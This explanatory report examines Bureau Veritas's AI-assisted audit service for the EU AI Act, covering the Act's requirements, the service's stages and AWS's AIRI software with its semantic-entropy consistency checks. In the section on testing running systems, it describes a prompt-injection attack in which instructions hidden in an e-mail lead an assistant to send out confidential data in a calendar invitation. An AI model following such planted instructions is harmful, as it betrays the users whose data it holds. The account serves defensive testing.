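# Bureau Veritas's AI-assisted audit service for the EU AI Act

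## What the AI Act requires and how compliance is checked

Bureau Veritas, a French inspection and certification company, launched its AI-assisted audit service on 1 April 2026. The commercial service assesses companies' AI systems against the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, reviews the client's documents and tests the AI system directly, and human auditors carry out the rest of the assessment.

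The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dates from June 2024. Two years later, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended it in many places. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording side by side and is the source for most of the provisions below.

### The risk classes

The Act classifies AI mainly by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect only on 2 December 2026.

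High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act's requirements apply to them. The level below has only transparency requirements. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act barely regulates the remaining systems.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that is already covered by EU product law and must undergo a third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates falls under employment (point 4).

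A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk requirements if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must still document its reasons and register the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and a program that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

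Much of the AI that companies now buy runs on language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose steps and operate tools, such as a database search or an e-mail account, to finish a task. A multi-agent system combines several agents.

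European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) classifies large language models as "general-purpose AI models", which the Act covers in a separate chapter. The Act has no special class for agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens applicants is high-risk, but the same agent would not be if it were used to book meeting rooms.

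### Who has to do what

Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a bank that uses it to hire staff is a deployer. If the bank builds such a program for its own use, it is both provider and deployer.

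A deployer can become a provider under Article 25. If the bank's personnel department uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it changes the system's intended purpose into a high-risk one, and the bank takes on all of a provider's obligations. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that a high-risk system has to meet:

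- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for biases in them.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before the system goes on sale, the provider writes a file that demonstrates compliance and keeps it up to date.
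- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must be able to log events automatically.
- **Article 13, transparency:** the deployer receives instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an "appropriate" level of each and withstand errors and attacks, such as the poisoning of its training data.

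None of the seven articles sets a pass mark for accuracy or bias. Article 9 requires testing against predefined metrics and thresholds, but the thresholds need only be appropriate to the system's purpose. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data without giving a number. Anyone checking a product therefore has to break these phrases down into controls, which are specific requirements that an assessor can check, such as human confirmation before the system takes a risky action. Much of the judgment in an assessment goes into defining these controls, before anyone reviews the product's documents.

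Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and clearly assigned responsibilities.

Deployers have a shorter list of duties, set out in Article 26. They must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. The provider, not the deployer, must prove that the product meets Articles 9 to 15.

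### The two routes of conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements before the system goes on the market. Article 43 offers two ways to do this.

Under internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. Its staff verify that the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and examine the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. They also check that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for compliance, and adds the CE marking. No outsider has to see the documentation before the system goes on sale, but an authority can demand it afterwards, and the provider has to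 keep it for ten years.

Under Annex VII, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and testing data. It can require more tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

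If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. It then returns for periodic audits. If the system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives the provider detailed reasons.

The stricter route is the exception for Annex III systems, even though the law calls them high-risk. Providers of systems in points 2 to 8, which are seven of the eight areas, must use internal control. These areas include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and asylum. For most systems on the list, the company that made the system therefore carries out the conformity assessment.

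Providers of biometric systems, covered by point 1, may instead choose between the routes if they have applied harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and following them gives a provider a presumption of conformity. Common specifications, which the Commission can write as a substitute, serve the same purpose. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, the provider must go to a notified body. Since most of the standards are still unfinished, biometric providers would at present have no real choice. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

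The 2026 amendment did not change this division. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still has the earlier wording, and its first two paragraphs match those in Osborne Clarke's copy. The amendment changed paragraph 3, which covers AI in regulated products.

The maker of a medical device or lift that contains high-risk AI follows the procedure in the law for that product, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The recitals of the amending law, published on EUR-Lex (the EU's online collection of its laws), address a concern among manufacturers by clarifying that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a notified body to assess the whole product. Manufacturers may still rely on harmonised standards instead where product law allows it. The amended Article 43 requires them to have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's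 requirements for the system.

If the AI in a product is also listed in Annex III, the product procedure takes precedence. Cars and aircraft are mostly governed by their own laws instead of these rules.

The Commission's AI Office supervises, among others, many systems whose maker also built the general-purpose model inside them. The amendment also makes the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment such a system needs before sale.

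Article 43 empowers the Commission to move any of the seven self-assessed areas to the notified-body procedure, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. All seven are still self-assessed, as they were in 2024. The first outsider to check a hiring-software vendor's assessment may well be a regulator, after something has gone wrong, unless the vendor has already paid for an audit.

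### What a breach can cost

Article 99 sets three tiers of maximum fines. For a large company, each maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned practice (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% |
| Breaking the duties of providers, deployers, importers, distributors or notified bodies, or the transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
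| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |

The 7% maximum fine applies only to banned practices. A vendor whose hiring software fails Articles 9 to 15 falls in the middle tier, so with a turnover of €2 billion it could be fined up to €60 million. It could be fined up to €140 million if it sold a tool that infers employees' emotions from their faces at work, which Article 5 prohibits except for medical or safety reasons.

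Fines for small and medium-sized enterprises are capped at the lower of the two amounts in every tier. A company of this size with a turnover of €20 million that breaches a provider's duties faces a fine of at most €600,000 rather than €15 million. The amendment extended the lower cap to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps", except for banned practices. When setting a fine, authorities consider factors such as the gravity of the breach, whether it was intentional or negligent, and the technical and organisational measures the company had in place.

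Not all of these duties apply yet. The amendment postponed those for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### Self-assessment, advice, audit, certification and accreditation

People use these words loosely, and sellers of compliance services have little reason to be strict about them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can serve as an example for all five.

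In a **self-assessment**, the company's own staff compare the product with the requirements. For hiring software, this is also the legal procedure, called internal control under Annex VI, and the declaration the company signs at the end has legal force. A company can also assess itself informally with a checklist, which produces an unsigned internal memo.

**Advice** is help from an outside consultancy. A consultant might notice, for example, that the instructions for use give no accuracy figures for older applicants, then propose a test and draft the missing pages. The consultant tries to help the client succeed, but the client remains responsible for the product. The Act bars notified bodies from consulting for the companies they assess, partly because someone who helped write a file is badly placed to judge it.

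A **third-party audit** is an examination by an outside organisation that had no part in building the product. The auditor compares the software with stated criteria and reports the findings, for example that the logs are complete but nobody in the test could override a rejection. The criteria may be the articles of the AI Act, a technical standard or the auditor's own list, and the report is of little use to a reader who does not know which. An audit does not have to end in a pass or a fail. A bank considering buying the software might ask for an audit even though no law requires it.

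**Certification** goes further. The outside body attests in a certificate that something meets a specified standard, usually for a fixed period with checks in between. The company could obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, but this would cover the company's procedures and would not establish that the ranking program treats applicants fairly. A certificate under Annex VII of the AI Act would cover the program itself, but the company cannot get one because hiring falls under point 4 of Annex III, and the procedure for point 4 does not involve a notified body.

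**Accreditation** is a national body's check that a certification company is competent and impartial enough to issue a given kind of certificate. In France, Cofrac does this. The maker of the hiring software is never accredited for its product, but it can look for an accredited certifier. Each accreditation has a specific scope, so a firm accredited to certify quality management in factories still needs accreditation for AI. To become a notified body under the AI Act, an accredited firm still needs a separate designation by a member state.

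## What Bureau Veritas launched and what a client receives

Companies pay Bureau Veritas to examine their ships, buildings, products and procedures, partly so that customers and authorities will believe the results. An AI audit applies the same service to software. Bureau Veritas dates from 1828 and belongs to the CAC 40, the index of forty leading companies on the Paris stock exchange. It reports 82,000 employees and services in 140 countries in its company profile, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about €3.26 billion.

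In its press release of 1 April, Bureau Veritas (2026) announced an "AI systems audit" for European companies that want to assess and demonstrate their compliance with the AI Act. The firm developed the service with AWS. The service relies on AI Risk Intelligence (AIRI), a program from the AWS Generative AI Innovation Center, which helps AWS customers design and deploy AI. Bureau Veritas adapted the program to its own audit procedures.

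The AWS Summit Paris, an event for AWS's customers and partners, took place on the same day. AWS listed Marc Roussel, the Bureau Veritas executive vice-president quoted in the press release, as a keynote speaker. The press release does not mention the summit, and it is unclear how much Roussel told the audience about the new service. Ogundipe (2026), who attended, recalls in *My Experience at AWS Summit Paris 2026* that Roussel talked about deploying AI at scale and the difficulty of getting from experiments to production. Ogundipe does not mention an audit, but gives the talk only one sentence, so Roussel may still have discussed the service.

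The press release also doesn't mention AI agents. The AWS blog post *Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions?*, which AWS News dates to 31 March 2026, discusses them heavily, but it presents AIRI as a way to check companies' AI agents for security and governance problems. The phrase "an audit run by AI agents" could describe, at most, the two stages of the Bureau Veritas service that AIRI automates.

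### From the pre-audit to the report

Bureau Veritas's press release lists four stages before the report: a pre-audit, a document review, an on-site audit and direct testing. Its service page, *Responsible AI Assessment*, lists only three, leaving out the pre-audit and putting the testing before the site visit.

Bureau Veritas says on its service page that it agrees the scope with the client before starting, and that it helps clients work out their role under the Act and the risk class of their systems. This probably happens in the pre-audit, though Bureau Veritas does not explain what that stage involves. The vendor would describe its products and customers, and the two sides would agree, for example, that the assessment covers the ranking software but not the chatbot on the vendor's website. People presumably do this work, since the only tasks Bureau Veritas says AIRI automates are the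 document review and the testing.

For the document review, the vendor submits its technical documentation, policies, a description of its governance processes and any evidence it keeps for regulators. AIRI compares this material with a list of controls and gives the auditors what Bureau Veritas calls "clear indicators" of weaknesses. For example, the instructions for use might not explain how a recruiter can override a rejection.

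Direct testing examines the AI system itself and, according to the service page, covers its robustness, transparency, explainability and behaviour. Bureau Veritas has not published its tests, but a robustness test could involve submitting the same CV twice, with a trivial change of layout, to see whether the applicant's rank changes.

Bureau Veritas' fact sheet *Turn EU AI Compliance into a Competitive Advantage* describes this stage as "automated validation of generative AI systems". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, but many high-risk systems do not. A conventional credit-scoring model, for example, takes in figures about a borrower and returns a number. The service page does not limit the testing to generative AI, but it does not explain how AIRI would test a scoring model either, so a bank with such a model should ask before signing.

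Bureau Veritas sends human experts to the client's site to check its organisational practices, its governance and how it runs the AI system day to day. The fact sheet calls them "certified experts" without naming the certificate. A visit is a good way to find out whether staff follow the documented procedures. For example, an auditor at the vendor's office could ask the support staff what they do when a customer reports that the software has rejected every applicant over fifty. If nobody knows, the written incident procedure is of little use.

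Bureau Veritas says that automation cuts the audit from several weeks to a few days. It gives no figures to support this and does not make clear whether the few days include the site visit. On the service page, it more cautiously tells clients that the duration depends on the scope, the complexity and the number of AI systems. The saving is plausible for reading documents, which software does much faster than people, but automation does not shorten interviews or site visits.

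Bureau Veritas also promises on its service page that qualified auditors stay "in control of all critical decisions", but it does not define a critical decision. An auditor might check all of AIRI's conclusions against the underlying documents, or only those that AIRI marks as serious or doubtful. If AIRI wrongly rates a weak oversight procedure as adequate, an auditor who checks only the marked conclusions will probably never open that part of the file. AWS's blog post includes a step in which people validate the results, but its example is a development team running AIRI on its own product, and Bureau Veritas may have arranged the work differently.

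At the end, the client receives what Bureau Veritas calls an independent maturity report, meaning a report on how well developed the client's practices are. It sets out which of the Act's obligations apply and where the client falls short, and ranks recommendations by risk and impact. It also covers the organisation around the product, including whether staff have the skills to oversee an AI system and whether the company could manage many more of them. The vendor might learn that its logs are in good order but that its customers cannot realistically overrule the ranking, a problem it should fix first. Bureau Veritas does not publish a scale of maturity levels or a pass mark.

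Bureau Veritas's descriptions of this document conflict. Its service page describes the assessment as "not a formal compliance audit or certification", while its fact sheet advertises a "credible third-party certification report". The service page is the safer guide because it is more detailed and directly addresses whether the assessment is a formal audit or certification. Clients can hire Bureau Veritas afterwards to help carry out the improvements.

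### The eight pillars and where they come from

Bureau Veritas organizes its assessment under eight "standardized pillars". The press release lists them as security, robustness, data privacy, governance, fairness, explainability, controllability and transparency. The fact sheet and the service page also list eight, but they combine privacy and security into one pillar and add safety, which the press release omits.

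Safety here means that the system does not produce harmful output. A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose has a safety problem even if it is secure against hackers, respects its users' privacy and gives the same answer every time. The press release oddly omits safety from a list that it says covers "the full spectrum of risks". Since the service page includes safety and describes what the assessors look for, the omission is more likely a mistake in the announcement than a gap in the service.

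The version with safety closely matches a list by AWS. On its page AWS's *Responsible AI*, the company defines responsible AI by eight "core dimensions". They have the same names as the pillars on the fact sheet, except that AWS writes "veracity and robustness" where Bureau Veritas has only "robustness". Most of the short definitions match as well:

| Pillar | Bureau Veritas' fact sheet | AWS |
|---|---|---|
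| Explainability | Evaluating system outputs | Understanding and evaluating system outputs |
| Controllability | Monitoring and steering behavior | Having mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior |
| Transparency | Enabling informed choices | Enabling stakeholders to make informed choices |
| Fairness | Assessing stakeholder impacts | Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders |
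| Governance | Supply chain best practices | Incorporating best practices into the AI supply chain |
| Safety | Preventing harmful outputs | Preventing harmful system output and misuse |
| Privacy and security | Protecting data and models | Appropriately obtaining, using, and protecting data and models |
| Robustness | Accuracy under pressure | Achieving correct system outputs, even with unexpected or adversarial inputs |

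The likely reason is that Bureau Veritas built its service on AIRI, software that AWS built with its own Responsible AI Best Practices Framework, according to the AWS blog post. Bureau Veritas names no standard as the source of the eight pillars, and the wording suggests that they come from AWS, its technology supplier. The word "standardized" therefore doesn't imply a European harmonised standard.

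Several of the pillars correspond to requirements of the AI Act, and the service page words them more like those requirements. Under controllability, Bureau Veritas asks whether people can monitor the system and intervene, which is close to the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Article 15 covers robustness and security. Risk management, training data quality and event logging each have their own article in the Act but no pillar of their own. They could come under governance, fairness or robustness, but Bureau Veritas has not published a table that assigns the articles to the pillars. A vendor that wants to know whether it meets Article 12, which covers logging, should ask for the findings article by article.

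AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams that build AI systems, has ten dimensions instead of eight because it separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness. AWS tells readers not to use the guide as "a compliance or assurance checklist" and names the EU AI Act among the rules that each organisation must interpret for itself. The warning applies to the guide and not to AIRI, which can check a system against whatever framework its user chooses. Still, a good result on all eight pillars would not by itself establish that a system meets the Act, because someone must first translate the law into controls, which AWS's dimensions do not do.

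### Markets and uptake

Bureau Veritas offers the service to large and mid-sized companies. It planned to begin in the second quarter of 2026 in France, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. Germany, the EU's largest economy, is not among these first markets.

The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so the British version relies on international standards instead, "notably ISO" according to the press release. Bureau Veritas does not specify which ones. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, is the most likely candidate, since the service page already includes its principles in the general assessment. A British company may still need the EU version, because the AI Act can apply to organisations established outside the EU, as AWS tells its customers. A London vendor whose software ranks job applicants in Paris is a clear example.

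In June the firm promoted the service again, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris. Bureau Veritas (2026) announced a 25-minute session there with Jean-Baptiste Gillet, an industry director at its French branch. The announcement repeats the stages, the promise of a few days instead of weeks, and the list of pillars that omits safety. It does not mention any clients or results.

By early December 2026, Bureau Veritas still had not publicly named any clients for the service or published prices, a sample report or the number of completed assessments. It had also not announced a launch outside Europe, although the April press release includes plans to expand beyond Europe and adapt AIRI to other countries' rules. Eight months is a short time for a service of this kind, and companies rarely advertise that an auditor has found gaps in their compliance. But without named clients or a sample report,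 every statement about how well or how fast the service works comes from the two companies behind it.

### The survey behind the 68% figure

In its press release, Bureau Veritas makes the case for the service by reporting that 68% of companies struggle to interpret the AI Act and 60% have yet to set up the governance they need to comply. A footnote attributes these figures to an AWS survey, *Unlocking France's AI Potential 2025*. The firm adds that non-compliance can cost up to 7% of annual revenue, a maximum that applies only to banned practices.

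The 68% figure also appears in the European edition of that survey, which AWS commissioned from the consultancy Strand Partners. Amazon's announcement of the European results states that 68% of businesses "struggle to understand their responsibilities" under the Act. AWS repeats the figure in a blog post, specifying that it refers to the European businesses surveyed. Neither text gives the number of respondents or the question they answered. It is also unclear whether the 68% includes companies that do not use AI. Such companies were the majority at the time, since only 42% of European businesses used AI consistently, and they had little reason to study the Act. The following year's edition covered 17,000 businesses, according to Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI but startups signal early warning*, but the 2025 sample may have been a different size.

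The footnote may cite the wrong edition. In its summary of the French edition, AWS (2025) gave 68% as the share of French start-ups that had adopted AI. The French edition could also contain a 68% figure about the AI Act, but the claim in the press release has the same number as the European finding and almost the same wording.

In the fact sheet, Bureau Veritas says that 68% of companies "lack governance frameworks", but the press release gives 60% for that claim. The service page returns to the original meaning of the 68% figure, which is the share of organisations that struggle to interpret what the Act implies for their AI projects and "governance structures". That phrase may explain the mix-up, but the two claims are different, since a bank can have a well-staffed AI committee and still be unsure whether a particular tool counts as high-risk. The fact sheet also misnames the AWS software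 as "AI Responsibility Intelligence", so carelessness is a more likely explanation than a second survey result.

Even in its original form, the figure measures only how many businesses told a pollster in 2025, before the Digital Omnibus on AI changed parts of the law, that they found it hard to understand. It does not measure how many of them run a high-risk system or break any rule, and those companies have the most reason to pay for an assessment. AWS also has an interest in the result, because it supplies the software for a service that helps companies comply and uses the survey announcement to urge European governments to cut the cost of compliance.

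## How the AWS software assesses an AI system

Nearly everything public about how AIRI works comes from AWS. Segolene Dessertine-Panhard, the Innovation Center's technical lead for responsible AI, co-wrote two posts about it on the AWS AI blog. The posts are for prospective customers, so they outline the design and leave out most of the engineering. Bureau Veritas has adapted the software for its auditors but has not said what it changed, so its version may differ in places from the one described below.

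The earlier post, AWS's *Governance by design*, divides the process into three steps: the user supplies material, the software assesses it, and the user receives findings with recommendations. The material can include documents and source code. Bureau Veritas also mentions configurations, which are settings such as which tools an AI agent may use and whether it needs permission first.

### From a written requirement to a verdict

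AIRI takes its controls from a framework that the user chooses. AWS's examples are the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency; ISO standards; and the security lists of OWASP, a non-profit that tracks software vulnerabilities. AWS does not mention the AI Act among them, but it claims that the software can also assess "industry-specific compliance requirements", and Bureau Veritas presumably gave it requirements drawn from the Act. Neither company has published the resulting controls, which is a serious omission because so much of the judgment in an assessment goes into writing them.

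For each control, AIRI runs what AWS calls a reasoning loop. Suppose that a vendor of hiring software submits its files, and that one control, based on Article 14, requires that a recruiter can override an automatic rejection. The example is invented, but the four steps are AWS's:

1. **Criteria.** AIRI extracts from the framework what would count as meeting the control. Here the recruiter might have to see the rejection, have permission to reverse it, and be able to do so before the applicant is told.
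2. **Evidence.** AIRI searches the vendor's architecture documents, configurations and policies for relevant passages. It might find a page of the user manual about an "override" button and a settings file that lists each user's permissions.
3. **Comparison.** A language model compares the evidence with the criteria. The manual describes the button, but the settings file gives only administrators permission to press it.
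4. **Verdict.** AIRI concludes whether the vendor has effectively implemented the control. In this case it should conclude that the vendor has not, since ordinary recruiters cannot use the button.

A conventional compliance program would use fixed rules instead. It might search the settings file for a line such as "override = on" and pass the product if it found one. This kind of check takes little computing and gives the same result every time, but it fails as soon as a developer renames the setting, and it would have missed the problem with the permissions. AWS argues that AIRI can cope with new designs and frameworks without being rebuilt, because it compares the purpose of a control with the evidence. That is an advantage for the AI Act, whose requirements are mostly statements of purpose. The drawback is that nobody can check a language model's judgment by reading a rule, and the judgment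 may change from one run to the next.

Mistakes can also occur before the comparison. If AIRI misses the settings file in the second step, the model will compare the manual with the criteria correctly but still reach the wrong verdict. An auditor who reads only the verdict and the quoted evidence would have difficulty noticing the mistake, because neither mentions the missing file. To catch it, the auditor would have to know what else the vendor had submitted.

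It is unclear whether one model performs all four steps. The "agents" in AWS's post are the AI agents that AIRI assesses, and AWS does not describe AIRI itself as a multi-agent system. It mentions only "LLM-based evaluations" (evaluations by large language models). One model could carry out the loop through a series of instructions, or one agent could search for evidence and another give the verdict. A separate agent that looked for overlooked files would help with the problem above, but two agents built on the same model would probably overlook some of the same files.

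AWS sells a related agent, Security Agent, which reviews software for security flaws and carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. *Governance by design* recommends it to customers alongside AIRI but does not present it as part of AIRI.

### Testing the running system

Documents describe how a system should behave, and sometimes how it behaved when they were written. Direct testing means giving the running system an input and examining what it does.

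AWS gives the example of a company whose AI assistant has access to e-mail, calendars and customer records. An attacker sends an employee an e-mail with instructions for the assistant hidden in the text. When the employee asks for a summary, the assistant follows the hidden instructions, searches for confidential data and sends the data out in a calendar invitation. The employee sees only a harmless summary. OWASP lists this type of attack, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", among its ten main risks for agentic applications in 2026.

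The assistant never exceeds its permissions, since it is allowed to read e-mails, search records and create invitations. Ordinary security software looks for unusual movements of data, so it may miss the theft. AWS names several controls that could have stopped or detected it, including human confirmation before risky actions, continuous checks on permissions, and monitoring data that a risk manager can understand.

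In a document review, AIRI would look for evidence of the confirmation step. If the design document specified that the assistant asks the user before sending anything outside the company, AIRI could reasonably pass the control. A tester would instead send the assistant an e-mail containing malicious instructions, ask for a summary and see whether the assistant sends a calendar invitation. The assistant might fail because the developers never built the confirmation step, or because they built it for e-mails and forgot about calendar invitations, and the documents might not show either mistake.

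Many requirements, however, can't be checked by observing how a system behaves. Questioning the system would not reveal where a vendor got its training data, who is responsible for reporting incidents, or how long a customer keeps the logs. A test may also show that a system treats older applicants worse without showing why. An assessor therefore needs both methods, and the most useful findings may come from cases where their results contradict each other.

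AWS's *Governance by design* describes AIRI's direct testing in only one sentence. The software performs "dynamic testing" of generative AI systems, checking for semantic consistency and potential vulnerabilities. Semantic consistency presumably means that a system gives equivalent answers to questions that mean the same thing. A tester could ask a personnel chatbot "How many days of leave do I get?" and "What is my holiday allowance?", then compare the answers. If the chatbot says 25 days to one and 30 to the other, at least one answer is wrong.

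The number of tests matters too. If an assistant resists all of a hundred booby-trapped e-mails, it could still fall for up to about 3% of such e-mails, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure assumes the hundred were typical of what attackers send, but real attackers look for the e-mails that will get through. AWS has not published how many tests AIRI runs, who writes them, or whether they resemble real attacks, so a client cannot tell how far to trust a clean result.

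### Measuring disagreement with semantic entropy

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so it can give different answers to the same question. In an audit, a vendor could therefore pass a control one day and fail it the next with the same documents.

AWS's remedy is to repeat each evaluation several times and measure how consistent the conclusions are. If they vary a lot, AIRI refers the control to a person. AWS calls the technique semantic entropy, a term from research at the University of Oxford.

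Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero if one outcome is certain, and it rises as more outcomes become likely. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that ordinary entropy is misleading for language, because people can express the same meaning in many ways. In its example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, even though the model now gives the same answer 90% of the time.

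Kuhn and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy over meanings. They take several answers from the model, sort them into clusters with the same meaning, and add up the probabilities within each cluster. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes this decision, and when the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, it was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. The formula is:

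SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here c is a cluster of answers with the same meaning, p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into that cluster, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum is over all clusters. In the Paris example, the clusters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33.

Calculating p(c) requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which companies do not always reveal. For such cases, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler "discrete" version, which uses the share of answers in each cluster. If seven out of ten answers fall into one cluster, its probability is 0.7. This version worked about as well in the paper's experiments, and it is easy to apply to an assessor's verdicts.

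The Oxford researchers wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model might well give a different one next time. They scored the method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Across thirty combinations of models and tasks, with ten answers per question, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer is true.

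Semantic entropy is informative, but about one time in five it ranks a wrong answer as more certain than a right one. The largest model tested, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, is small by today's standards, and the result may not hold for the much stronger models now available.

The task also differed from AIRI's. Farquhar and colleagues asked questions about trivia, biology and elementary mathematics, and withheld the texts that contained the answers because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. AIRI works from the client's documents. One of the two experiments by Kuhn and colleagues is closer to this, since the model read a paragraph before answering. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 in that experiment, compared with 0.83 on trivia questions without a text. However, finding a fact in a paragraph is still much easier than deciding whether an oversight procedure is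 adequate.

The reading experiment also gives some idea of how often a model is wrong without any sign of doubt. When the model answered incorrectly, its ten samples fell into 1.77 clusters on average. There is always at least one cluster, so an average that low means all ten samples had the same meaning for at least 23% of the incorrectly answered questions. A method that looks for disagreement could not have flagged these answers. A few of them may have been correct but marked wrong, because the researchers marked answers automatically by their overlap with a reference answer.

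Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. In compliance work, this could happen with a misunderstanding of the law. If a model's output wrongly states that a yearly review of rejected applications satisfies Article 14, the same error will probably appear on every run.

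### Ten runs on one control

The following example is invented because AWS has not published any. AIRI evaluates the control about overriding rejections ten times, and each run ends in "met" or "not met". The last two columns show the results under two possible thresholds, if a person reviews every control whose entropy is above the threshold.

| Split of the ten runs | Calculation | Semantic entropy | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
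|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 | Verdict stands | Verdict stands |
| 9–1 | −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) | 0.33 | Human review | Verdict stands |
| 5–5 | −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) | 0.69 | Human review | Human review |

An even split gives the highest entropy possible with two verdicts, so any sensible threshold would send it to a person. But with a 9–1 split and a threshold of 0.5, AIRI accepts the majority's verdict, and the auditor may never learn that one run reached a different verdict. That run may have been the only one to detect that the settings file gives the permission only to administrators.

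A lower threshold catches more of these cases but takes the auditor more time. If an assessment covers 300 controls and 40 of them split 9–1, a threshold of 0.3 gives the auditor 40 more controls to examine than a threshold of 0.5 would. Bureau Veritas promises to cut the audit from weeks to days, and whether it can depends partly on the threshold.

The formula also treats passes and failures alike. Nine runs for "met" and one for "not met" produce the same 0.33 as the reverse, although the consequences are very different. A vendor that wrongly fails a control will probably complain and get someone to look again, while one that wrongly passes has no reason to complain. An auditor could reasonably require unanimity for a pass and accept a clear majority for a failure, but AWS does not mention such a distinction.

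Even without a shared misunderstanding, unanimous runs can miss a verdict that the model sometimes reaches. If the model would reach "not met" in 10% of all possible runs, ten runs will still all reach "met" about 35% of the time (0.9^10), giving an entropy of 0. More runs would reduce this problem but cost more.

Additional runs would not reveal a wrong verdict if every run makes the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose the vendor's manual describes the override button in detail, but the developers removed the button from the product last spring and the submission lacks the settings file. All ten runs use the same manual and return "met". The entropy is 0, as it would be if the button existed, so the software does not send the control to a person under either threshold. A direct test or a site visit could reveal the mistake.

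AWS treats differing results between runs as a sign that the evidence is ambiguous or insufficient. This will often be the cause, and a human should then review the evidence and perhaps request more documents. But results may also differ because the control is badly worded. If it requires "timely" human intervention, a review within a week may pass in some runs and fail in others, however complete the vendor's file is. The auditor should then rewrite the control, preferably before applying it to the next client.

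The clustering also requires judgment. In one case that Farquhar and colleagues report, some answers dated a product launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. Their method put these compatible answers in different clusters and treated the model as uncertain. An assessor has the same problem with "met" and "met, with minor gaps". If AIRI compares only the verdicts, it may make the opposite mistake and miss a disagreement about the facts. Two runs may both return "not met", one because the button does not exist and the other because it missed the page that describes the button.

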